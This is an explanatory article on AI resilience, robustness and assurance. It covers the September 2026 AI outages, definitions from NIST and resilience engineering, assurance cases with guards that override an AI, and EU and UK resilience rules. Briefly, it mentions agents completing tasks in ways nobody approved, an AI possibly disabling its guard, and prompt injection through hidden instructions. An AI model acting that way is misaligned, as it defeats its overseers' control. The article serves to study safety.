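# Resilience of AI systems beyond technical robustness, and the role of assurance

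## What robustness, resilience and assurance mean

Resilience, in artificial intelligence (AI), is the ability of an AI system, or of the people and organisations that depend on one, to absorb a disruption, recover from it and adapt. Robustness is narrower, and means that a system keeps performing as intended when its inputs or conditions vary. A system can pass every technical test of accuracy and robustness and still leave its users without a fallback when it becomes unavailable. Assurance is measuring, evaluating and communicating whether a system or an organisation is as trustworthy as someone claims.

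On Thursday 3 September 2026, three of the most widely used AI services failed within hours of one another. OpenAI's ChatGPT went down at 10:58 a.m. US Eastern time, affecting 15 of its components, including login and search, according to International Business Times Australia's *ChatGPT's Outage Drew Over 340,000 Reports*. Anthropic's Claude returned elevated errors on several models, including Opus 5, both on its website and through the interface that other companies' software uses. xAI's Grok also went down. All three were fully back about four hours and forty minutes after ChatGPT went down. ChannelNews' *AI Outage* reported that OpenAI blamed a routing error and xAI an outage at its computing centre in Memphis. Anthropic announced a fix without publishing a detailed cause. None of these accounts concerned the quality of the models' answers.

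A software firm might have tried Opus 5 on its own code, found it accurate and filed its documentation in good order, but none of this would have helped at eleven that morning. Anthropic was the firm's provider, the organisation that supplies an AI model or system. The firm was a deployer, an organisation that uses such a system in its own work. It needed a fallback, another way of delivering the service when the AI is lost or nobody can trust it. Whether it could find one quickly depended on substitutability, which is how easily a user can replace an AI component or its provider.

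Cursor, a coding tool, also failed, even though drawing on models from several providers might have given it a fallback. The company pointed to the simultaneous trouble at Grok and Claude. Concentration risk arises when many users depend on the same few providers. Correlated failure is the failure of several systems at once, or in the same way, from a shared cause. The outages exposed concentration risk, but it is unclear whether they were correlated in this sense. ChannelNews found no confirmed evidence of a common third-party provider, and by its timeline Grok's trouble began about an hour and a half before ChatGPT's, which is some evidence against a single trigger.

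The published figures also don't measure how much work stopped, because they count complaints. Downdetector, a site that collects users' complaints, logged more than 340,000 reports about ChatGPT worldwide. *Global AI Blackout* (Tiwari, 2026) gave over 35,000 from the United States and 2,800 from India. A firm that switched to another tool in five minutes and a firm that sent its staff home could each have filed one report.

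### Four neighbouring terms

NIST, the US standards agency, distinguishes reliability, robustness, security and resilience in *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of a risk management framework that it is now revising. Reliability is the ability to perform as required, without failure, for a given time under given conditions. Robustness is the ability to maintain a level of performance under a variety of circumstances. A secure system preserves confidentiality, integrity and availability through mechanisms that keep out unauthorised users. A resilient system withstands unexpected adverse events or changes, or at least degrades "safely and gracefully" when necessary.

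By these definitions, ChatGPT had a reliability failure on 3 September. No company reported an attack, so there is no sign of a security failure. Resilience is harder to judge, because it depends on whose resilience is meant and to what. OpenAI fixed its routing error within about an hour, which is a respectable recovery, but a firm with no fallback recovered only when its provider did. Any claim about resilience therefore needs to specify both, for example a particular service's resilience to the loss of a particular supplier.

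NIST's categories overlap in places. It treats security as including resilience while calling the two distinct, which is hard to apply to an outage that involved no attacker. It also extends robustness to unanticipated uses, which other writers would class under resilience. Manipulation resistance belongs to both security and resilience. It is the ability of an AI system to withstand attempts to steer it, and of people to withstand attempts to steer them through the system.

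Reliability and resilience come apart most clearly on a graph. *Resilience in Trustworthy Wireless Systems* (2026) follows a performance indicator p(t) over time and treats reliability as a matter of how likely the curve is to fall below the intended level. If p₀ is that level, the reliability of a system over a period T is

R(T) = Pr[ p(t) ≥ p₀ for every t from 0 to T ].

This expression doesn't describe how far the curve falls, how long it stays down, or whether it recovers. Suppose a hospital's dictation service fails once a year and stays down for three days, while its translation service fails every week and recovers in two minutes. Dictation is more reliable, with no failures in 51 weeks out of 52, but translation is more resilient. The wireless paper concludes that neither quality implies the other, and *Developing a Quantitative Resiliency Approach* (2026) explains that a highly reliable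 system may have no capacity to reroute or repair itself.

Fault tolerance lies between robustness and resilience. *Trustworthy Edge AI* (2026), which covers models that run on devices close to where data arise, uses the term only for failure modes that designers have defined in advance, and expects a resilient system to anticipate and adapt as conditions keep changing. Fraunhofer IKS, a German research institute that works on safety-critical AI, draws a similar contrast with robustness in *Understanding resilience* (2022). It describes a robust system as doing the same thing more sturdily, while a resilient one changes what it does, as an ant colony does when someone moves it to a new habitat. The institute also holds that reliability concerns internal faults and resilience the outside world. This rule works only once the boundary of the system is settled, because the same fault can be internal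 or external depending on where the boundary is drawn, as with the routing error, which was internal to OpenAI but external to its customers.

### From Holling's lakes to Woods's four senses

Fraunhofer IKS traces the word "resilience" to the fifteenth century, when it was a legal term. Francis Bacon later used it for the ability of a body to return to its original state after a force has acted on it. In everyday use, the word still suggests springing back.

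In *Resilience and Stability of Ecological Systems*, the ecologist C. S. Holling (1973) defined stability as a system's ability to return to equilibrium after a temporary disturbance, and resilience as its ability to absorb change and still persist. For example, the numbers of a predator and its prey can be plotted as a point on a plane. From some starting points the two populations spiral back towards a balance, and from others one species dies out. Holling called the set of starting points that lead back the domain of attraction. Stability concerns how quickly and smoothly the populations return to balance, while resilience concerns how large the domain is and how far conditions would have to shift before every path led to extinction.

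A system can therefore fluctuate wildly and be very resilient. Holling's example was the forest community of the spruce budworm, an insect pest, which he judged resilient because of its instability. A system can also seem steady while having little resilience. Fishing fleets on the Great Lakes fished lake sturgeon, lake herring and whitefish heavily for a long time, until the populations dropped abruptly. None of them showed any sign of recovering when the fishing eased. Holling warned that holding the yield at a steady maximum might itself shrink the domain, so that a rare event the system could once absorb would make it collapse. He admitted that measuring a domain takes far more knowledge of the system than anyone usually has. He advised managers to keep options open and to assume that future events would be unexpected.

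Four decades later, the word "resilience" had spread through engineering and had several meanings. David Woods of Ohio State University is a leading figure in resilience engineering, the study of how organisations cope with surprise. His *Four concepts for resilience* (Woods, 2015) distinguishes rebound from trauma, robustness, graceful extensibility, and the sustained ability to adapt to future surprises. Someone who wanted to prove resilience would need different evidence for each.

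Bacon used resilience to mean rebound, which is confusingly close to what Holling had called stability. Recovery times and a log of past outages provide much of the evidence for it. When resilience is used as a synonym for robustness, the evidence comes from testing the system against disturbances chosen beforehand, such as garbled inputs or a surge in traffic. These tests can be rigorous, but they cover only the disturbances the testers chose.

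Graceful extensibility is the opposite of brittleness, the sudden collapse of performance when events push a system past its limits. A system with this quality adapts at those limits by finding new resources or changing its priorities, as an emergency room does after a mass casualty event. *Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness* (Woods, 2016) proposes measuring the risk of saturation by comparing a system's remaining capacity with what present and coming demands will require. Suppose the software firm's ten engineers have 80 working hours a day and have already committed 70. If losing the coding model adds 40 hours of manual work, the firm is 30 hours short. Testing the model could not have revealed this shortage, because it depends on how much spare time the engineers have.

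Evidence of sustained adaptability has to cover years. It should show whether the organisation reworked its plans after the last surprise and whether it still has people who can do so. Woods (2018), in *Resilience is a Verb*, recommended studying the surprises that an organisation handled well as closely as the ones that hurt it. A buyer cannot study a product this way before its first use.

Making a system more resilient in one sense can make it less resilient in another. Composite power poles are more robust than wooden ones, but they cost more and make rebound harder, according to the Energy Academic Group's *Practical Applications of Woods' Four Resilience Concepts*. A certificate of "resilience" for a power line would therefore mean little unless the certifier specified which sense it covered.

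Woods also proposed a reason why brittle systems look healthy. Staff notice trouble early and work around it so fluently that managers see only the smooth result. Managers may then cut the spare capacity that made the workarounds possible. Steady catches on the Great Lakes misled people in much the same way. Woods's cases from emergency medicine, space mission control and internet operations give good reason to think such adaptation matters, but little idea of how much of it a particular organisation needs.

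### An unsettled word in AI

The term is even more ambiguous among people who work with AI. In September 2026 ITPro's *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?* gathered the views of more than 50 experts, who did not entirely agree on a meaning. Most defined the term in terms of their own discipline. For people who run backups, it means restoring a system after an AI agent (software that acts on its own towards a goal) has deleted or corrupted something. For security teams, it means treating each agent as a new kind of identity to control, and for governance teams, it means having proof to show regulators. For people who run infrastructure, it means not being exposed to any single model's outages, prices or plans. This last meaning is the one that fits the September failures.

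Many of the people quoted work for companies that sell security or governance tools, and their definitions unsurprisingly resemble their products. Searches for "AI resilience" had risen 4,500% in a year in the UK alone, so the term is commercially valuable. The feature still makes a useful point about how agents fail. An agent can finish its task and deliver a result after working in a way nobody would have approved, whereas a server that fails usually stops. Silent degradation is a related problem, in which the quality of outputs falls while the system still appears to work normally. This is harder to notice than an outage, and a deployer with a good fallback will never switch to it if nobody notices the need.

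In *Towards Resilient Artificial Intelligence*, Eigner, Eresheim and colleagues (2021) tried to widen the term more systematically. They argued that an AI system is not resilient if its use is "fraught with fundamental mistrust" or if nobody is responsible for it. In support, they cited four dimensions of resilience (societal, economic, organisational and technological) that the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, had devised for critical infrastructure such as power and transport, not for AI. The scheme is a useful reminder that resilience depends on more than working technology. But Eigner and colleagues confined the rest of their survey to technical matters, and the report behind the scheme, Kourti's *Towards Testing Critical Infrastructure Resilience* (2014), also concentrated on the technological dimension. Kourti already described resilience as a "catchword"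 and asked whether anyone could measure or test it.

### Assurance and its tools

Assurance addresses that question. The term comes from accountancy, and the UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024) applies it to AI in three steps. Assurers measure how a system functions by gathering data, evaluate the data against benchmarks in standards or regulation, and communicate the result to those who must decide whether to trust the system.

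Every such exercise needs a claim, a criterion, evidence and an assessor. The software firm might claim that it is resilient to the loss of its model provider for one working day. The criterion could be that customers still get urgent fixes within four hours. That figure is the firm's impact tolerance, the most disruption to a service that its operator has decided in advance it can tolerate. The evidence might be the timed record of a drill in which somebody cut the connection without warning. The assessor could be the firm's own audit staff or an outside company. In the UK, a national body, UKAS, attests to the competence and impartiality of outside assessors. The exercise fails if any of the four is missing. The UK government makes this point about shared standards, arguing that without them "we have advice, not assurance". A firm that claims only to be "resilient" has named no criterion,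 so no evidence could count against its claim.

The main tools differ in what they can establish. The UK government's list of techniques includes most of those below, but not the assurance case, which comes from safety engineering.

| Tool | What the assessor does | What the result can show |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Identifies and ranks what might go wrong in building or using a system | Which disruptions the organisation has thought about |
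| Impact assessment | Anticipates wider effects, for example on equality, human rights or the environment | Who is likely to bear the harm |
| Testing | Measures performance on chosen tasks under chosen conditions | How the system behaved under those conditions |
| Audit | Checks a system or organisation against stated criteria and reports a finding; a bias audit looks for unfair outcomes, a compliance audit for breaches of policy or law | Whether the thing examined met the criteria at that time |
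| Formal verification | Uses mathematical methods to establish that a system satisfies a precise requirement | That the requirement holds wherever the mathematical model fits |
| Conformity assessment | Follows a set procedure to show that a product meets legal or standard requirements before sale or use | That the product met those requirements |
| Certification | Issues a certificate, often after tests and inspections, for a limited period | That a named body stands behind the finding while the certificate lasts |
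| Assurance case | Builds a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a stated claim about a system is true in a stated setting | Why the claim should convince, and which evidence it hangs on |

All of these can help to assess resilience if the assessor applies them to the right thing. A bias audit of Opus 5 would have given the same result before and after 3 September. A trial afternoon without the model would have been more useful to the firm's customers, and would have tested the firm as much as the software. The UK government's account of what assurance can cover allows for this, as it includes training data, models, systems and the "broader operational context".

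Before an assessor can start, somebody has to decide what the claim of resilience is about. Resilience can mean a property of the AI system, the continuity of a service that uses AI, whichever model it runs on, or society's capacity, through its people and institutions, to cope when AI fails or misleads them. According to Cambridge Judge Business School's *Cambridge Risk Symposium 2026* (2026), speakers at a July 2026 meeting leaned towards this third, widest view and used fuel poverty to argue that technical performance alone cannot prove a system resilient. Disruption can come along five dimensions: economic, when a supplier fails or raises its prices; environmental, when power or water runs short; cyber, when an attacker poisons or steers a model; social, when nobody remembers how to do the work without AI; and regulatory, when the rules change.

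## The view that resilience is a property of the AI system

Many engineers who build aircraft controls and nuclear shutdown systems treat resilience as a property of the system itself, as do many people who write AI standards. They argue that this makes providers accountable. A provider sells a particular system with a version number and documented limits, so a regulator can break something in it and time its recovery. If the provider promised recovery in ten minutes and it takes an hour, the provider has to answer for the delay. A regulator cannot run a comparable test on a promise about the resilience of an organisation or a society, and often no single party is to blame if that promise fails. Resilience built into a system also benefits every deployer, including a small clinic that has no engineers and will never write a contingency plan.

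### What the rules ask of the system

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, puts this view into law for high-risk systems, which include many used in health care, education, hiring and policing. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, these systems must reach "an appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. They must also be "as resilient as possible regarding errors, faults or inconsistencies" that may occur inside the system or in its environment, particularly through its interaction with people or other systems. The article requires technical and organisational measures to achieve this. Robustness may come from redundancy, meaning spare components that take over when others fail, and redundancy may include backup or fail-safe plans.

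Article 15 also requires developers of systems that go on learning after sale to eliminate the risk of feedback loops or reduce it as far as possible. For example, a hiring tool that learns from its users' past hires might slightly favour graduates of one university. Recruiters who follow its advice hire more of those graduates, so the next round of training data contains more of them and the preference grows. A further paragraph requires resilience against outsiders who try to alter a system's behaviour. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) takes robustness in that setting to mean that the system keeps operating as intended while people deliberately try to subvert its safeguards. *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (2026) counts eight requirements in the article and finds that they address a wider range of AI-specific risks than any of the Act's other high-risk provisions.

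The Act's wording is oddly soft for a view that rests on accountability. "As resilient as possible" sets no minimum, since a badly designed system may already be as resilient as its design allows. Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025) point out in *Lost in Vagueness* that the provisions contain no parameters, metrics or acceptability thresholds. The Act leaves those to later standards, and the one robustness standard the EU had adopted when they wrote only surveys ways of assessing neural networks.

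*Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) turns Article 15 into checks that a third party could carry out. The checks cover whether anyone has exposed the system to extreme loads and rare cases, whether anyone monitors incoming data for drift away from the training data, and whether anyone has deliberately injected faults in a setting close to real use. It also interprets Article 15 as mandating fallback mechanisms, which goes further than the wording, under which a provider "may" use backups.

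Tamponi and colleagues think the missing thresholds cannot come from a general law. A tester first has to settle "robustness of what" and "robustness to what", and both depend on the use. A video filter for children does less damage when it blocks some harmless clips than when it lets a harmful one through. A shop that uses cameras to spot thieves may prefer the opposite balance and accept false alerts. Tamponi and colleagues want general standards to define the vocabulary and separate standards for each field to set the tests. On this view, resilience is still a property of the system, but it cannot be judged by examining the system alone.

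The US definition, from NIST, is broader and applies "resilient" to AI systems "as well as the ecosystems in which they are deployed". Either can be resilient by withstanding unexpected events or by keeping its functions and structure through change. An ecosystem has no single provider or version number. However, the security concerns listed beside the definition, such as poisoned training data and stolen models, all relate to the model. NIST leaves the choice of metrics and thresholds to human judgment.

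### Putting a number on a disruption

Reliability engineers have long measured how often systems fail. The best-known metric is mean time between failures, the hours of operation divided by the number of failures. A service that runs for 1,000 hours and fails four times has a mean time between failures of 250 hours and a failure rate of 0.004 per hour. *Reliability, Resilience and Human Factors Engineering for Trustworthy AI Systems* (Mishra, Rao and colleagues, 2024) proposes these metrics for AI and applies its framework to status records from OpenAI and other platforms.

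Failures are harder to count in AI systems. A pump wears out slowly, but a model that classifies the mood of social media posts can get worse quickly when slang changes, and an update may make it better than it was when new. Mishra and colleagues count any deviation from expected performance as a failure, so someone first has to specify the expected performance. The metric also leaves out recovery time. A hospital dictation service that fails once a year scores about fifty times better than a translation service that fails every week, however long each stays down.

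Recovery shows up on the resilience curve, which follows quality of service over time. Let q(t) be the quality at time t as a share of the intended level, so that 1 means full service and 0 means none. A disruption pulls the curve down, the curve stays low for a while, and it climbs again as people or software repair the damage. The area between the curve and the line at 1 represents the service that users lost. Over a period of T hours, the score is one minus the lost area as a share of the whole:

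S = 1 − (1/T) ∫₀ᵀ [1 − q(t)] dt.

Two invented systems, each measured over 24 hours, illustrate the score. System A drops to 40% of full service for 6 hours, then recovers in a straight line over the next 4. It loses 0.6 × 6 = 3.6 hours' worth of service during the drop and 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 during the recovery, for a total of 4.8. System B runs at 80% all day without anyone noticing and loses 0.2 × 24 = 4.8 hours' worth. Both score 1 − 4.8/24 = 0.80.

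| Illustration | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Score over 24 hours | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Lowest quality | 40% | 80% |
| Time below half quality | 6 h 40 min | None |
| Time below 90% quality | 9 h 20 min | 24 h |
| Score over 48 hours, if A stays repaired and B stays unnoticed | 0.90 | 0.80 |

The scores match because S is the average quality over the period, and very different days can have the same average. A clinic that cannot use the service below half quality loses most of a working day with A and no time with B. A clinic that needs 90% quality loses the whole day with B. Neither clinic could tell from the score which system to buy.

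The score also depends on the period chosen. Over a year, A's bad day lowers its score only to 0.999, so a provider can hide almost any outage by averaging over a long enough period. The formula also assumes that every lost unit of service does equal harm. But A's users can see that something is wrong and turn to a fallback, while B's users keep trusting it, which is the danger of silent degradation. A wrong answer that a nurse acts on may do far more harm than no answer. Nor has B recovered from anything. A buyer using the score should ask for the period, the lowest point, and the times to detection and recovery as well.

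### Why testing runs out

A curve describes a disruption that has already happened, but a regulator wants to know about those that haven't. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) explains why more testing can't provide this information when failure would be catastrophic. Bloomfield and Rushby come from the engineering of critical systems, where a fault is the cause of trouble, an error is the wrong internal state that follows, and a failure is a departure from specified or expected behaviour. Engineers can avoid faults, or tolerate them by correcting errors before they become failures. They can also manage the failure itself, for instance by making a faulty train stop safely. Resilience comes last. It is recovery or adaptation after an unsafe failure, such as revising the signals after a crash, and it may come at considerable cost.

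All the aircraft of one modern type may make 100 million to a billion flights in their lifetime, at about 90 minutes each. Regulators want no catastrophic failure in any of those flights, so the rate has to stay near one in a billion hours. If testers run a system for n hours without a failure and know nothing else about it, they can claim only about an even chance that it will survive another n hours. Supporting a claim about a billion hours would therefore take about a billion hours of testing, or around 115,000 years. Testing a thousand copies at once would still take more than a century.

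Aircraft are certified because engineers have evidence beyond test results. They examine the design and build confidence that it contains few or no faults. Given that confidence, n hours without failure support a prediction of roughly 10n more failure-free hours. Testing for 10,000 hours can then justify 100,000 hours of flying in the first year, and that year's record helps to justify flying in the next.

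Training sets an AI model's millions or billions of weights by experiment, and nobody can yet understand the resulting design well enough to conclude that it has no faults. Rare faults make this problem worse. Bloomfield and Rushby use an example from the safety engineer Philip Koopman in which two systems each fail about once in a million uses. The first has 100 serious faults, each of which causes a failure once in 100 million uses. The second has 100,000, each of which causes a failure once in 100 billion uses. After a billion uses, testers will have found all the first system's faults but only 1% of the second's, so they can keep repairing the second for years without making it much safer.

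Testing is still useful for a tool whose failures do little harm. Testers can support a claim of one failure in a thousand uses if they properly sample the real conditions of use. But a good test score is only a small part of the argument that a model is safe enough for use in an aircraft.

### Guards

Bloomfield and Rushby propose trusting the AI as little as possible and building a simpler, separate component around it, called a guard, which checks what the AI is about to do and overrides it when necessary. For example, an AI can be allowed to fly a drone freely within a permitted block of airspace, because conventional navigation equipment can detect when the drone strays and steer it back. The strong claim then depends on the guard, which engineers can examine with established methods.

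Guards get harder to build when they need to understand a scene. In March 2018 an Uber self-driving car in Arizona killed a pedestrian who was walking a bicycle. Its sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software kept changing its classification of her, from vehicle to other to bicycle to unknown, and never correctly predicted her path. A guard that relied on the same software's output would have had the same problem. A simple emergency brake with its own radar avoids this, but it covers only some kinds of accident and may brake for harmless objects such as a cardboard box.

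The two authors compare eight arrangements and favour a layered one, as in nuclear power stations. One AI system drives, a second with different sensors or training watches for danger, and a conventional backup stops the car if both miss something. Only the backup supports a strong claim. The second AI is meant to make the backup's interventions rare enough for passengers to tolerate. Two systems that each fail once in 10,000 uses would fail together once in 100 million only if their failures were independent, and the hardest scenes tend to be hard for both.

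For the same reason, they distrust guardrails inside a language model. Such a guardrail works from the model's own reading of the conversation, so it inherits the model's mistakes. They would rather developers provided connections through which others can attach outside checks. They welcome the work of a rival school that tries to make the AI itself trustworthy through careful training and automated examination, but they do not think it amounts to assurance for most current uses.

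### Building an assurance case

An assurance case combines the guard, the tests and the reasoning in a hierarchy of claims, each resting on smaller claims or on evidence. In *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025), written largely inside the US Department of Defense, the top claim of every case is that, within stated limits, the system will do its job at an acceptable level of risk for as long as it exists. For resilience, the top claim needs to specify a disruption.

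For example, an AI might steer a drone at 20 metres per second as it inspects power lines beside a motorway. A guard turns the drone back when it comes within 70 metres of the edge of its permitted area. The top claim is that whenever the AI steers towards the motorway, the drone stays inside the area and resumes its inspection within two minutes. Four smaller claims support it.

| Claim | Evidence | Doubt |
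|---|---|---|
| The guard knows the drone's position to within 5 metres | Surveyed test flights | Someone could jam the satellite signal |
| The guard halts any outward movement within 2.5 seconds | Timed trials with the heaviest load and a weak battery | Wind could push the drone outwards |
| The AI cannot delay or disable the guard | Analysis of the software and separate hardware | A later update could connect the two |
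| The drone returns to its route within two minutes | Trials with injected faults | The AI could repeat the same mistake |

The argument connects the evidence to the top claim. At 20 metres per second the drone covers at most 50 metres in 2.5 seconds, and its position may be wrong by 5 metres, so it needs 55 metres and has 70. Wind raises a doubt about this argument. A 10-metre-per-second tailwind increases the drone's speed over the ground to 30 metres per second, so it needs 75 + 5 = 80 metres and the claim is false. The designers can move the guard's line further in, or limit the claim to tailwinds of up to 5 metres per second, when the drone needs at most 67.5 metres. They chose the 70 metres before anyone thought about wind, and tests on calm days would have supported that choice.

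Bloomfield and Rushby say the argument should have no gaps, and no credible new information should be able to overturn it. Critics should look for such information, and any remaining doubts must be recorded, with reasons to think they pose negligible risk. The evidence must also support a useful claim. A motorist could rely on "the guard stops the drone in time under every permitted condition", but not on "we flew 500 trials", which only describes the work done.

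Kapusta and colleagues add that the assurance case must be kept up to date after launch, with new checks when the AI or its surroundings change. They also warn that if the work is divided, security testers may try the usual software attacks while a safety board checks a robot's mechanical parts, and both may pass the robot even though a misleading pattern in front of its camera could make it move dangerously. A single case makes that gap easier to see because someone has to explain in writing why the separate checks are sufficient together.

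### Where the system ends

Unlike the drone, which has one job, a general-purpose model has countless uses, and nobody can list all their dangers in advance or specify a guard for each. For these models, Bloomfield and Rushby turn to resilience. They expect trouble well before any AI matches people at everything, from systems that are merely good enough and cheap enough to replace human services. Some of that trouble will build up slowly, as jobs disappear or false information recirculates, without any single output that a guard could block. They recommend that public agencies, citizens' groups and the organisations that own the risks watch for effects on society. They also recommend training people who work with AI and loosening the connections between systems, so that one failure doesn't set off the next. Where harm would be irreversible, recovery would come too late, so they would use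 the same methods only for early warning.

Two engineers who start from the specified system therefore propose remedies that no provider can build into it. They also say that many disasters happen when designers draw the system's boundary too narrowly and components that work as required interact badly. San Francisco has reported dozens of incidents in which self-driving taxis obstructed emergency crews, which a taxi can do without hitting anything.

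The drone's assurance case has the same gap. Suppose the company that supplies the AI goes bankrupt and switches off its servers after the power company has let its human inspectors go. Every entry in the table still holds, and the drone never strays over the motorway because it never leaves the hangar, but nobody inspects the power lines. Article 15 might not help either, since a system that stops safely could have an excellent fail-safe plan. The firms that lost access to ChatGPT or Claude in September 2026 were in this position.

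Defenders of the view can reply that a provider should answer for what it controls. If resilience included a customer's staffing, a provider with a weak product could blame the customer for having too few inspectors. Wider claims are also much harder to test. Nobody can write a specification for a society, repeat its crises under the same conditions or say in advance everything it must withstand. Bloomfield and Rushby's own reasoning gives this point some support, because their method cannot begin without a known function and setting.

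The reply works well against open-ended claims but poorly against modest ones. For example, the power company could switch off the AI without warning and count how many pylons its staff inspect over the next three days. That test involves people, contracts and a supplier, and it would produce a more definite measurement than Article 15 requires.

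## The view that resilience is the continuity of a service that uses AI

The drill at the power company would measure how many pylons were inspected, and the AI would matter only as one way of inspecting them. Financial supervisors already regulate banks and insurers on this principle. They assume that any technology will eventually fail, and they ask whether customers can still make payments or claims when it does. Many specialists in power, water and transport think the same way.

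The approach suits AI because an organisation can prepare for a model's failure without knowing in advance how it will fail or settling Bloomfield and Rushby's doubts about hidden faults. A bank can rehearse a day without the model, and the same rehearsal prepares it for a bankrupt provider, a severed cable or a bad update. The approach also puts responsibility on the organisation that chose to rely on the AI, which knows its own staff and customers far better than the provider does.

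### How the rules work

Two UK regulators share the work. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) supervises the soundness of banks and insurers, and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) looks after customers and markets. The rules took effect in March 2022, and firms had until 31 March 2025 to meet them in full.

A firm first identifies its important business services. The PRA defines these as services that a firm provides to an identifiable external user, and whose disruption could threaten the firm's soundness, an insurer's policyholders or, for some firms, the country's financial stability. Making payments qualifies, but running the payroll doesn't because it serves the firm's own staff. An AI model counts as part of the chain of activities behind a service and can't be listed as a service itself. The same applies to a risk team's clearance when nobody can execute a trade without it.

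The firm then sets an impact tolerance for each service, and its board must approve the tolerance. The tolerance must include a length of time, such as 24 hours, and may add a volume, such as a share of normal capacity. The PRA tells firms to ignore how likely a disruption is and what might cause it. Staff assume that the service has stopped and work out how long it could stay down before causing unacceptable damage. If a five-day outage would endanger financial stability, the tolerance must fall within five days.

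Staff next map the people, processes, technology, facilities and information that the service depends on, including whatever outside suppliers provide, because the firm remains responsible when a supplier fails. At this stage a bank may discover that a vendor has added a language model to the bank's payment software.

The firm also chooses scenarios that are severe but plausible. The FCA's *Operational resilience* (2026), a review of firms' own assessments, gives the 2025 outages at Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Cloudflare as examples. After the September 2026 outages, a bank could hardly call the loss of several AI providers implausible. Severity has an upper limit, since the PRA accepts that some firms could not stay within tolerance without electricity or telecommunications.

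Finally, the firm tests whether it can stay within its tolerances, using a paper exercise, a simulation or live systems. The PRA wants the tests to include scenarios in which the firm expects to exceed its tolerances, because managers and supervisors need to know where a service breaks. The firm describes the results and the remaining weaknesses in a written self-assessment. The FCA reported good progress in March 2026 but acknowledged that many firms would still struggle to stay within tolerance after a severe cyberattack or a major outage at a supplier.

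The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, covers similar ground in more technical detail. Financial firms must test their continuity plans at least once a year. All but the smallest must use independent testers, internal or external, for their wider testing programme. Firms that the authorities select must also have specialists imitate real attacks on their live systems at least every three years. Every firm must keep a register of its contracts with technology suppliers and, for suppliers that support its critical functions, a tested plan for moving the work elsewhere or back in-house.

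Neither set of rules treats AI as special. BaFin, the German financial supervisor, confirmed this in non-binding guidance on applying DORA to AI. According to Jones Day's *BaFin's Expectations for ICT Risk Management and the Use of AI* (2026), firms should fully include AI, particularly language models, in their existing governance, testing and supplier controls.

### Trustworthy systems and surviving services

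*The AI Resilience Gap* (Shelby, 2026) argues that many firms have not done this, and proposes the AI Resilience Framework as a method for doing so.

Shelby, a computer scientist at Oxford, divides the rules that govern AI in a regulated firm into two groups. The EU's AI Act, the NIST framework and the international management standard ISO/IEC 42001 concern trustworthiness, which covers whether a system is accurate, fair, explainable and well documented. The UK's operational-resilience rules and DORA concern whether a service keeps running. Trustworthiness assessors examine a model for bias or harm and request documents from the supplier, while operational-resilience assessors check a service for intolerable interruptions and ask whether anyone could replace the supplier. A bank can satisfy the trustworthiness assessors completely even if it depends on one company's model to process its payments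 and has no alternative.

The resilience rules already apply in full, whereas most of the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems start in December 2027 or later. A bank that schedules all its AI work around the Act will therefore be late in complying with the resilience rules.

Shelby partly blames the way firms divide the work. Data scientists and model-risk teams look after trustworthiness, operations staff look after continuity, and the two groups rarely share a register. The paper gives no figures for how often this happens, but a 2026 survey of 196 firms by the Bank of England and the FCA offers indirect support. Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) reports that 86% of the firms used AI and that outside suppliers provided 53% of the AI systems with the greatest potential impact. Many firms rated their cloud suppliers as both critical and hard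 to replace, but only a minority had tested exit plans. The cloud findings fit Shelby's complaint, although they concern cloud computing more than AI models.

### Silent degradation

Shelby considers silent degradation more characteristic of AI than outages. Shelby's example is a lender that starts to attract a new kind of customer. Its credit model still scores every application on time and its monitors show no problem, but the scores become less and less accurate for the new customers. The lender records no disruption, because the service never went down. Engineers who run large computer networks call this grey failure, in which a component is neither fully working nor fully broken, and Shelby thinks AI makes it the normal case. A provider can also cause silent degradation by changing the model behind a connection its customers already use.

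Other features of AI make such failures harder to catch or contain. A model may give different answers to the same input, so investigators can't always reproduce an error. Attackers can hide instructions in a document that the model reads, a technique called prompt injection. An agent may repeat a mistake thousands of times before anyone intervenes.

Shelby is only partly right that regulators didn't design the resilience rules to detect failures like these. The PRA already tells firms that a service which keeps running with "insufficient integrity" is outside its tolerance, and that carrying on can do more harm than stopping. DORA calls for tests of scenarios in which the quality of a function "deteriorates to an unacceptable level". A lender whose service is always available but always wrong therefore already has a problem under both. However, the rules don't specify how many wrong decisions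 amount to a disruption, and a time limit doesn't help because nobody knows when to start counting.

Leach (2026) argues that a system has not recovered until someone has checked its behaviour, and that firms should set one target for restoring the service and another for restoring trust in its answers. Restoring trust could take far longer, because staff may have to find and correct every decision the model made while it was wrong. The paper, *How AI is Reshaping Enterprise Resiliency*, was written for the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, with contributions from a software vendor.

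### Shelby's five steps

Shelby wants firms to extend the rules they already follow instead of setting up a separate AI bureaucracy. Firms would first create a register of every AI component that supports each important business service, including components inside purchased software.

In the second step, the firm rates each component for criticality (how badly its failure would hurt the service) and for substitutability. A component is substitutable if the firm could adopt another model or provider with acceptable effort and time. It is degradable if the service could stay within its tolerance by falling back on something simpler, such as manual work or fixed rules. It is irreducible if no workable alternative exists. The two ratings produce four tiers.

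| Tier | Type of component | What the firm should do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | High criticality, irreducible | Inform the board, obtain assurance from the provider, plan an exit, and redesign the service to make the component replaceable |
| 2 | High criticality, degradable or substitutable | Set a tolerance for running without the AI, and rehearse the switch regularly |
| 3 | Low criticality, irreducible | Contain it, and make sure that critical services don't come to depend on it |
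| 4 | Low criticality, substitutable | Apply ordinary monitoring and control of changes |

A component can move up a tier with no change to its software. For example, a bank's AI assistant for customers belongs in Tier 2 as long as a staffed contact centre could take over its work. If managers fall into the trap that Woods described and cut the centre's staff because the assistant performs well, the assistant moves towards Tier 1.

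The third step is to set tolerances for wrong answers as well as outages. The firm decides in advance how bad the answers can get before it treats the service as down. It then watches for changes in the incoming data and regularly tests the model on cases whose answers the firm already knows.

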